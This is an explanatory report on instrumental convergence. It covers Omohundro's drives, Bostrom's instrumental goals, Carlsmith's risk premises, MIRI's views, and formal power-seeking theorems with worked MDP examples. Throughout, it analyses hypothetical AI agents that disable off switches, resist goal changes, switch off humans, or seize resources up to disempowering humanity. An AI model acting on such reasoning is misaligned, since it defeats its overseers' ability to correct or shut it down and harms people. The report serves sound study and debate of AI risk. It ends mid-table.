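# Instrumental convergence: whether goals, physics or economics favour seeking power

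## What the instrumental convergence thesis says

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave it its standard wording in 2012, developing an idea from two earlier papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Most discussion of the thesis concerns artificial intelligence, because it supports an argument that a very capable machine could endanger people even if nobody had designed it to be ambitious or hostile.

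The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee from a shop. No coffee will arrive if somebody switches the robot off on the way, if it loses its money, or if a technician changes its goal to fetching tea. A robot that picks whatever makes coffee most likely therefore has a reason to guard against each of these, even though its builders didn't give it a fear of death or a liking for money. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who made the example well known, argued in Scientific American that such a robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. The thesis is called "convergence" because a robot would have much the same reasons if its goal were stamps or mathematical proofs instead of coffee.

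### Goals, utility and reward

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. The robot's final goal is coffee, and a charged battery and a few coins are instrumental goals. An instrumental goal that serves a wide range of final goals is called a convergent instrumental goal. The agent need not feel any urge towards it. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that few people have a "drive" to fill out a tax return, but filing one averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals.

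Power, in general, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many, perhaps all, of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power, since an agent that still exists has at least some power to pursue its goals, and money or information gives it more.

To say what an agent will do, theorists need an account of how it chooses. The standard one is that it picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

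EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Whether the robot disables its off switch depends on how much better it considers one outcome than another, not just on how it ranks them. Suppose that coffee is worth 10 to the robot and no coffee 0, and that there is a one-in-ten chance of somebody switching it off on the way. Setting out at once has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Disabling the switch first has an expected utility of 10, if this always works and loses no utility, so the robot disables the switch. If the robot also cares about its owner's wishes, coffee fetched with a disabled switch might be worth only 8, and setting out at once is better, by 9 to 8. If it were worth 9.5, the robot would disable the switch, even though it ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes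 the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Expected utility theory allows any final goal, but it makes an assumption about how the agent reasons. Tarsney adopts this assumption and concedes that it is substantive.

Much of the formal work uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Its basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. For the coffee robot, a state might record where it is, whether it holds a cup and whether it is switched on. A reward function assigns a number to each state, say 1 for "coffee delivered" and 0 for everything else, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other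 policy earns more reward. The discount rate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. At a rate of 0.9, a coffee that arrives one step later counts for nine-tenths as much. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a set of course notes, also describes the agent as acting as if everything might end at each step, with a probability of one minus the discount rate. On that reading, the agent can expect ten steps at a rate of 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99.

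Instrumental goals appear even in very small models of this kind. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot earns a reward for each can and a penalty of 3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Returning to the charger earns no reward, but it can be the best action when the battery is low.

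Russell used an equally small model in a 2019 public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In Russell's MDP, the only reward comes from fetching coffee, a "human" has some nonzero probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy presses the button. One of the replies from the AI researcher Yann LeCun was that the motive vanishes once the robot has delivered the coffee. He is right that this kind of instrumental goal lasts only as long as it serves the final one, but the robot still has the motive until it delivers the coffee.

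Russell's sketch also leaves out any downside to pressing the button. Suppose that pressing it delays the coffee by one step and removes a one-in-ten risk of shutdown. If prompt and certain coffee is worth 1, setting out at once is worth 0.9 and pressing the button first is worth the discount rate. The optimal policy is therefore to press the button for a robot with a discount rate of 0.99, and to go straight for the coffee for a robot with a rate of 0.8. The button is useful to both robots in the sense that either would gain from removing the shutdown risk without delay, but only the more patient robot presses it.

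### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so even a very intelligent robot could have coffee as its final goal. The name comes from geometry, because the thesis treats intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with possible agents at nearly any point between them. In Bostrom's examples, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi.

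Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any end. The thesis is compatible with objective moral facts, and even with the view that a *fully rational* being would be moved by them, so long as an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps those facts. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how easy they would be to build or which of them a given training method will produce.

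Critics have questioned both the thesis's definition of intelligence and its relevance to real systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, reports an objection by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, but argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals and revise them, and that such a machine would not hold on to an arbitrary goal. Bales et al. reply that many people have had both general intelligence and dangerous aims without ever examining their goals in this way. They also report a worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions and training methods will constrain the goals of real systems, so we may learn little about those goals from a claim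 about nearly all possible ones.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goals from its intelligence. Bostrom presents instrumental convergence as a complement to that thesis that still lets us predict some of the machine's behaviour.

### From "useful" to "likely to be pursued"

Bostrom's statement of the thesis has two parts. The first is that, across "a wide range" of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to succeed if it attains any of several instrumental values. The second, which he infers from the first, is that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list of such values includes self-preservation and acquiring resources.

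The word "implying" marks an inference from what would help an agent to what agents will do. Bostrom supports it by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to it and to act on them. In the same paper, he describes conditions that can weaken the inference. For instance, better technology has to be worth the resources needed to get it, and an agent with rivals of similar strength may find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

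Two philosophers have split the thesis into separate claims. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the claim that power, technology and resources would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction and adds a third, much stronger claim. Thorstad calls these Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but this report uses plainer names.

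| Claim | Content | The case of money |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness claim | Having power, resources and so on would help achieve most final goals. | Nearly everyone could use more money. |
| Pursuit claim | Most capable agents are likely to pursue these things, given the costs and the alternatives. | Most people work for pay, but few organise their lives around becoming billionaires. |
| Catastrophic pursuit claim | Most capable agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. | Very few people rob banks, and almost none try to rule the world. |

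The usefulness claim is easier to defend than the pursuit claim. Bales and colleagues observe that even an AI system that cares only about proving theorems could spend money on research assistants or computing time. On some definitions, the usefulness claim is trivial. If "power" just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone by definition, but Gallow notes that the same is true of birthday candles you can have without giving anything up. The pursuit claim is harder to defend because an agent may not seek everything it would find useful. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow is not going to try for it, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery but would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares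 about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several final goals may refuse to advance one of them at the expense of the rest.

The catastrophic pursuit claim also concerns how far AI systems would go to get resources. Someone who wants a monthly salary is pursuing money, and this harms no one. An argument that AI systems will seek *some* resources therefore does not establish that they will take control from humanity. That conclusion also needs premises about how much they will seek and what they will be willing to sacrifice.

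Writers often shift between the three claims. Bales and colleagues define instrumental convergence as the usefulness claim alone, then say that, given the thesis, "we might expect" advanced systems to pursue the goals in question. Gallow finds the same shift in the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, which can mean either that having resources would be good for it or that pursuing them would be its best option.

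### Favoured by what?

The claim that survival or power is a "favoured" strategy can rest on different grounds. One is rational choice, where a strategy is favoured if it is the best option for agents with most final goals. Bostrom's thesis and the theorems about it use this sense, though the theorists set different thresholds. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions. Tarsney starts from the idea that an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue the strategy. Gallow requires only that an agent facing *n* options should pick the strategy with a probability above 1/*n*, so with ten options the threshold is 10 per cent, compared with Tarsney's 50 per cent.

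Physical law might also support the thesis. Anything that acts, including the coffee robot, needs free energy, which is energy that can still be turned into work. The argument from physics is an attempt to infer from facts like this that matter generally tends to form systems that capture more energy, whether or not those systems have goals.

Competition and selection favour a strategy in a different sense, when those who follow it outlast or outnumber those who do not. This could happen even if most final goals gave no reason to adopt the strategy. For example, a café chain might try out a hundred designs of coffee robot and each year reorder the ones that deliver the most cups. After a few years, most of its robots would be good at keeping their batteries charged and avoiding people who might switch them off, even if no robot ever calculated an expected utility. Turner and colleagues mention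 a parallel in biology, convergent evolution, in which similar features such as flight evolve independently.

### The positions

Proponents such as Bostrom and Russell hold that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain resources, and that it will probably act on those reasons unless something in its design or situation prevents it. Others argue that energy flows or competition push agents towards seeking power, whatever goals they start with. Sceptics deny that an agent will seek power just because power is useful. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show that agents would pursue such goals to a catastrophic degree, and LeCun expects designers to put safeguards into any powerful machine's objective. Gallow and Tarsney partly accept the thesis. Gallow argues that rational choice favours only a few of the proposed means, and Tarsney argues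 that power is a convergent goal but often fails to predict what an agent will choose.

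## The case that almost any goal makes power worth having

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro arrived at the idea by asking what a machine would do if it could rewrite its own code. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that such machines would come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory, and would then show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A drive is a tendency that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. The better-known statement of the idea, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), came out in a conference volume in 2008.

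The derivation starts from the expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, presents the theorem as showing that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit it. An exploited agent loses resources and, by its own standards, gets nothing in return. Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person would pay $10 for each move to a preferred city, one lap would bring them back to where they started, $30 poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher utility than itself.

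Markets and natural selection also work against irrational behaviour, but only once a competitor exploits it. Omohundro argued that a machine examining its own code could find weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and would have a reason to fix them if the repair took few enough resources. These repairs would eventually turn the machine into a rational economic agent with an explicit utility function.

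Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, worked out what such an agent would do if its utility function counted only games of chess won against good players. This robot has the same reasons as the coffee robot to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, for instance by adding checkers to it. Money would buy chess books and tutors, and more computing power would help it choose better moves. A faster search algorithm would take resources to develop only once and would improve every later game. The utility function doesn't penalise theft or murder, so the robot would judge both only by their effect on its chess.

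The theorem alone doesn't establish these drives, because it allows any final goal. A robot that wanted to be unplugged could be perfectly rational too. The drives come from the chess goal together with facts about what helps to win at chess. The argument that machines will repair all their inconsistencies also has a gap. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or if it refuses to bet.

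But the robot doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to work out that it can't win while it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, dropped the economics and kept only this step. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom's version starts with an agent that already plans far better than people do, rather than requiring machines to rebuild themselves as economic agents. He asks which means would serve most of the goals such an agent might have, and names five, allowing exceptions to each.

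| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal. | The goal does not extend into the future, or copies of the agent can carry on the work. |
| Goal preservation | The agent will do more for its present goal later if it still has that goal. | A different goal would win it trust or save storage, or it wants to become a different kind of agent. |
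| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions. | It can rely on expert advice, or the extra ability costs more than it is worth. |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants. | The agent has no use for the technology, or values the future too little to invest in it. |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal. | It lacks the means to use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them. |

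For software that can copy itself, Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival, since a copy with the same goal will do the same work. But such an agent might still change its goals on purpose. If nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain, it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect the change. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which an agent makes itself want revenge even when revenge leaves it worse off, and reveals this to deter attackers. Philosophers have since disputed both the general rule and its exceptions. Bostrom also gives an exception for cognitive enhancement, the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

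Bostrom gives most space to resources. People often pursue wealth for status. He argues that a machine with no society to impress would still have reason to acquire resources beyond a modest level, because advanced technology would make matter and energy easy to obtain and useful for almost anything. One self-copying space probe could begin to colonise a large part of the universe after a single launch. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for that planet, or computers to plan how to use the planet.

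Even an agent with a goal as limited as making 32 paperclips might keep seeking resources. After making them, it could count them again to be surer that there were 32, and then build better equipment to check the count. Each check adds less than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the agent would continue if checking had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility. However, an agent that is already 99.9 per cent sure of success can gain at most a thousandth of the value of success from further checks. If it values leaving other people's property alone even slightly more than that, it will stop before taking any.

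Bostrom also warns against taking comfort from a machine that behaves well for instrumental reasons. A machine calculating the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this produced more digits, and destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

### From seeking power to catastrophe

None of this is yet a prediction that AI systems will take over. Carlsmith supplied the missing steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He set out six premises about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true.

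1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans, and they understand what they could achieve with power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
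4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence most directly. Carlsmith gives an example of a fault without power-seeking, in which a system running an electrical grid sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but engineers can correct the system. It becomes much more dangerous if it also breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists the engineers. Convergence is the reason to expect that a flawed goal will often lead to power-seeking of this kind. Premise 5 relies on it in part, because systems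 with a reason to keep power will work against attempts to correct them, though whether they succeed also depends on their abilities and on how people respond. Premises 1 and 2 are about technology and incentives, and premise 6 is a judgement about what would be lost.

Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical hypothesis and does not assume that AI systems maximise expected utility. He hypothesises that if a system of this kind plans in pursuit of a problematic goal, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He accepts that training might produce a system that never considers seeking power in these ways, but it would have to consistently pass over options it understood to be useful, which he calls "a delicate dance".

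One objection is that most people do not devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith answers that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the attempt costs a lot and pays little on average, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Gallow's refusal to pursue a billion dollars fits this account. On Carlsmith's view, power-seeking should become more common as an agent's abilities grow and gaining power gets easier. He also says that ethics and law restrain people, while an AI system may not share those ethics and may be harder to punish. Carlsmith examined these incentives further in 2025.

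In 2021, he put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He gave the first premise about 65 per cent. The other five then need to average only about 60 per cent each for the total to be 5 per cent, so someone can think every premise more likely than not and still arrive at a low total.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied this problem for two decades, are far more pessimistic. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, according to the institute's *The Problem*. MIRI (2026) repeated in May of that year that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

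MIRI's researchers argue that a useful system has to complete long projects in an unpredictable world, so it must keep working towards the same result and find ways around whatever blocks it. They call this goal-oriented behaviour. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who intervenes is an obstacle in the same way as a wall, and so is anyone who tries to shut the system down or change its goal. The researchers add that current training methods cannot reliably give a superintelligent system the goal its developers intend, and that more resources and control would help it achieve nearly any other goal. People could then die because the system takes the resources they need to live, removes them as possible rivals, or expands its industry so quickly that the planet becomes too hot or toxic.

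MIRI's main illustration is Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces and restricts its opponent's options because this helps it win. This supports instrumental convergence within chess, but Stockfish does nothing to stop a user from closing the program, because it models only the board. This is why Carlsmith's first premise requires systems to understand the effects of gaining power over people. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have that understanding, and to be as far ahead of people in the real world as Stockfish is at chess.

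Carlsmith and MIRI both accept instrumental convergence, so most of the gap between their risk estimates of 10 and 90 per cent must come from other premises. MIRI's researchers think it very likely that developers will give AI the wrong goals and that humanity would lose any conflict that followed. Carlsmith thinks there is a substantial chance at each stage that people will avoid or correct the problem.

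### A model with regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), two researchers associated with MIRI, turns part of the argument into mathematics. It describes a universe of *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent takes an action in each region. It has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. An action can change the state of its own region, and can also use up resources or add new ones to the pool. Regions affect each other only through this pool.

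When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes this total highest. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region.

The main theorem concerns a region *i* whose state makes no difference to the agent's utility. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without drawing any resources from region *i*. Suppose the agent could extract resources from region *i* without any lasting loss of resources, and use them to get more than *u* from the other regions. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from region *i*, because a plan that extracts nothing gets at most *u* from the other regions and so does worse than the plan that uses the extra resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that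 the result will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

Their "Bit Universe" makes this easy to quantify. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the cell, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions, a workshop and a meadow, with four cells each. The workshop starts with four 0s, and the agent gets one point for every 1 there at the end. The agent starts with no energy and is indifferent to the meadow.

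If the agent uses only the workshop, it can score at most 2 points, by burning two cells and spending the energy on the other two. If it burns the whole meadow instead, it can turn all four workshop cells into 1s and score 4 points. No other plan scores as much, so every optimal plan destroys the meadow.

Now suppose that the agent does care about the meadow and gives some value to each cell there that it leaves unburned:

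| Plan | Indifferent to the meadow | 0.4 points per unburned cell | 0.6 points per unburned cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the meadow alone | 2 | 3.6 | **4.4** |
| Burn two meadow cells | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Burn all four | **4** | **4** | 4 |

At 0.4 points per cell, the agent values the meadow but still destroys it. By a further theorem, the agent will extract a region's resources if using them elsewhere gains it more than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. Here the resources gain it 2 points, which is more than the meadow is worth in the middle column (1.6) but less than it is worth in the last (2.4).

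An agent that cares about a region may still destroy what its inhabitants value. In the original Bit Universe, such an agent wants 1s in the region, and it ends up burning almost every 0 or turning it into a 1. If the meadow's inhabitants like their 0s, they lose them either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people would be safe from a powerful agent of this kind only if its goals captured what those people value.

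### What the result depends on

One assumption is that resources from one region are useful in another. If energy from the meadow worked only in the meadow, the agent could never get more than 2 points and would have no reason to burn cells there or to spare them. Some of its optimal plans would include burning cells and others would not.

The agent must also have an unmet use for the resources. If we add a third region, a barren rock with four cells that nobody cares about, the agent can get all 4 points without touching the meadow. The physicist Frank Tipler similarly argued that resources in the real universe are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could take resources from both space and Earth. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 100 million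 more, so they doubt that extraction would use more energy than it yielded. Their reply works if the agent can always use more energy, as it could if the workshop had a million cells, but it fails when the workshop has only four. Bostrom's case of the endlessly recounted paperclips suggests that even agents with small goals may not run out of uses for resources.

The model also has no other agents who can fight back. Suppose the meadow's inhabitants resist, and overcoming them uses three of the four units of energy. The one unit left is not enough to improve on 2 points. If they offer two units in return for peace, the agent can get 3 points, so it accepts. If overcoming them uses no energy, it gets 4 points by force and turns the offer down. Some critics of Omohundro, including the AI researcher Mark Waser, had argued that cooperation is itself a convergent goal and that intelligent machines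 would therefore behave ethically. In this model, they are right only while the agent gains more from trade than from force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that is a reasonable assumption for machines not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. MIRI's researchers make the same point by noting that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

Two further simplifications limit what the theorem can show about real systems. First, the theorem's agent always finds the best plan, but a real system might never discover that it could strip a region of its resources. Second, the agent's utility depends only on outcomes, so it cannot object to theft itself, the way Thorstad objects to robbing a bank. An agent that cared about its methods could decline to take the meadow's energy even if it placed no value on the meadow.

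Within those limits, the theorem supports the pursuit claim as well as the usefulness claim, because it is about what every optimal plan includes. It does not measure how many of an agent's possible goals would meet its conditions. Turner and colleagues answer that kind of question by comparing large sets of reward functions.

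## Theorems on power-seeking by optimal reinforcement learning agents

Turner and colleagues model an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP) and ask what an optimal policy would do under different reward functions. The version of their 2019 paper published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, proves that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. An agent that shuts down has no options left, so staying switched on is also optimal for most reward functions if the agent is sufficiently patient.

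### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's running example has eight states. An agent, which could be the coffee robot, starts in a hallway. From there it can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state. The left room has an entrance, a lower state A and an upper state B, and the right room has an entrance, a lower state C and an upper state D.

| State | Where the agent can be at the next step |
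|---|---|
| Hallway | Left entrance, right entrance or shutdown |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |
| Left entrance | A or B |
| A (left, lower) | A or B |
| B (left, upper) | A |
| Right entrance | C or D |
| C (right, lower) | C or D |
| D (right, upper) | C or D |

In the right room, the agent can stay in C or D forever, or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in A, but whenever it enters B it has to leave at the next step. It can't return to the hallway from either room. So the right room has every option the left room has, plus a second place to stay.

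### Visit distributions

To compare the rooms exactly, Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. The policy's visit distribution is the list of these numbers, one for each state. If the discount rate is γ, the numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

At that rate, an agent in A has two policies. If it stays there, its visit distribution is 10 for A and 0 for every other state. If it alternates between A and B, the figures are about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. The figure for A is slightly higher because the agent is there first.

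We find a policy's value by multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up the results. Suppose A has a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.8. Staying in A is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, and alternating is worth 5.26 × 0.2 + 4.74 × 0.8, or about 4.84, so the optimal policy alternates. The visit distributions depend only on the environment. Together they list everything the agent can do from a given state, and we need the reward function only to find the best of them.

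Some options are never the single best, whatever the rewards. An agent in C could alternate between C and D, but it would do at least as well by settling in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such options "dominated" and can ignore them when checking whether one state offers more options than another.

### POWER

POWER, in capitals, measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

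POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and receives that reward whatever it does next. The measure is supposed to capture control over the future, which the current reward doesn't reflect.

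The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. A constant reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at a discount rate of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At 0.9, subtracting the current reward leaves 9, and multiplying by the fraction, 1/9, gives 1. At 0.99, 99 × 1/99 also gives 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent can collect from the next step onwards, and it lies between 0 and 1 if all the rewards do.

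Now suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

In the shutdown state, the agent gets the same reward at every step and cannot change it. The average of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

From C, the agent can settle in whichever of C and D has the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of C is 2/3.

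In A, the agent stays if A has the higher reward, which gives it R(A) per step. If B has the higher reward, the agent alternates between B and A, starting with B at the next step, and its weighted average reward is (R(B) + γR(A)) / (1 + γ). In both cases, the weighted average is the higher of the two rewards plus γ times R(A), all divided by 1 + γ. The higher reward averages 2/3 and R(A) averages 1/2, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

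| Discount rate | Shutdown | A (left room) | C (right room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The two rooms are almost equally good for an impatient agent, because it cares mainly about the next step, and from A it can be in either A or B by then. A patient agent loses more from being unable to stay in B.

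One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. In this environment, with these rewards, going into a room therefore seeks more POWER than shutting down. If the agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the states differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 0.9, for example, A and B have POWER of about 0.59 and 0.58. When the agent is patient, only moves that it can't immediately reverse, such as entering a room or shutting down, change its POWER much.

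The definition doesn't refer to other people, so an agent alone on an island could have a great deal of POWER. An official who commands thousands could have little if strict rules determined every decision they made.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If they all gave 1 to shutdown and 0 to all other states, POWER would be 1 at shutdown and 0 in both rooms. A sceptic could dismiss the figures above because nobody chooses a machine's rewards by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1.

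Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by grouping reward functions into orbits. An orbit contains every reward function you can get by shuffling one function's rewards among the states. If a function gives eight states eight different rewards, its orbit has 40,320 functions. If it gives 1 to two states and 0 to the other six, its orbit has 28, because there are 28 ways to choose the two states.

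We can check by hand, across this smaller orbit, whether the agent has more POWER in A or in C. (For a single reward function, POWER is the rescaled value, because there is nothing to average over.) "Outside" means the hallway, the shutdown state and the two entrances, none of which the agent can reach from A or C.

| The two states with a reward of 1 | Reward functions | More POWER in |
|---|---|---|
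| A and B | 1 | A |
| A or B, and one outside | 8 | A |
| C and D | 1 | C |
| C or D, and one outside | 8 | C |
| B, and either C or D | 2 | C |
| A, and either C or D | 2 | Neither |
| Both outside | 6 | Neither |

C wins by 11 to 9, with 8 ties. The paper compares this to an election in which each member of the orbit has one vote. "Most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, give C at least as much POWER as A if C doesn't lose this vote in any orbit. The same definition works for a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents uncertainty about the rewards, because we can shuffle the whole distribution among the states in the same way.

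This condition has to hold in every orbit, including those of unusual reward functions. But a tie within an orbit satisfies it, and a majority can be as narrow as 11 to 9.

### Why the state with more options can't lose

By the paper's Proposition 6.6, if one state's options contain a copy of another's non-dominated options, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. A copy exists if swapping some pairs of states turns the second state's non-dominated options into options of the first. In the example, swapping A with C and B with D turns staying in A into staying in C, and alternating between A and B into alternating between C and D. Both resulting options are available in the right room.

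To see why C can't lose to A, take any reward function R that gives A more POWER than C. Swap the rewards of A and C and those of B and D, and call the result R′. Three facts then settle the matter:

1. C has at least as much POWER under R′ as A had under R, because the agent can copy in the right room whatever it would have done in the left.
2. A had more POWER than C under R, by assumption.
3. C had at least as much POWER under R as A has under R′, for the same reason as in step 1.

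Together, these give C more POWER than A under R′. Each vote for A therefore has a matching vote for C. No two votes for A share a match, because swapping the rewards back recovers the original function. So C has at least as many votes as A.

In the orbit of 28 functions, the swap pairs "A and B" with "C and D". It also pairs each of the eight functions that have one reward in the left room and one outside with a function that has one in the right room. The two extra functions that favour C are ones that give a reward of 1 to both B and a state in the right room. From A, the agent can collect B's reward only every other step, while an agent in C can settle in the rewarded state.

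The proposition also gives both A and C at least as much POWER as shutdown for most reward functions. But it compares only two states at a time. The reward functions that give A more POWER than shutdown may not be the same ones that give C more POWER than A, so we can't conclude that most reward functions give C the most POWER and shutdown the least.

### From POWER to optimal actions

Proposition 6.9 connects POWER to optimal behaviour for certain choices. This needs proof because an optimal agent won't necessarily go where it would have more POWER. Suppose that two actions lead into separate regions, that the agent can enter each region only by taking the corresponding action, and that what it can do after the first action contains a copy of what it can do after the second. Then the first action seeks at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, and it is also optimal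 at least as often. Both results hold at every discount rate and apply to going right instead of left from the hallway. Turner and colleagues also suggest that a robot crossing a room containing a vase would usually have reason not to break it straight away, because breaking it would only remove options.

This proposition doesn't cover the choice between going left and shutting down. An agent that shuts down collects the shutdown state's reward from the very next step. An agent that goes left has to pass through the entrance first, so none of its options is an exact copy of shutting down. Thorstad, in a restatement of the theorem, infers that going left is optimal at least as often as shutdown at every discount rate. A small orbit shows that this is mistaken. Give one of the eight states a reward of −1 and all the others 0:

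| State with the penalty | Best first moves at a discount rate between 0 and 1 | Best first moves for the highest long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Any | Any |
| Shutdown | Left, right | Left, right |
| Left entrance | Right, shutdown | Any |
| A | Right, shutdown | Right, shutdown |
| B | Any | Any |
| Right entrance | Left, shutdown | Any |
| C | Any | Any |
| D | Any | Any |

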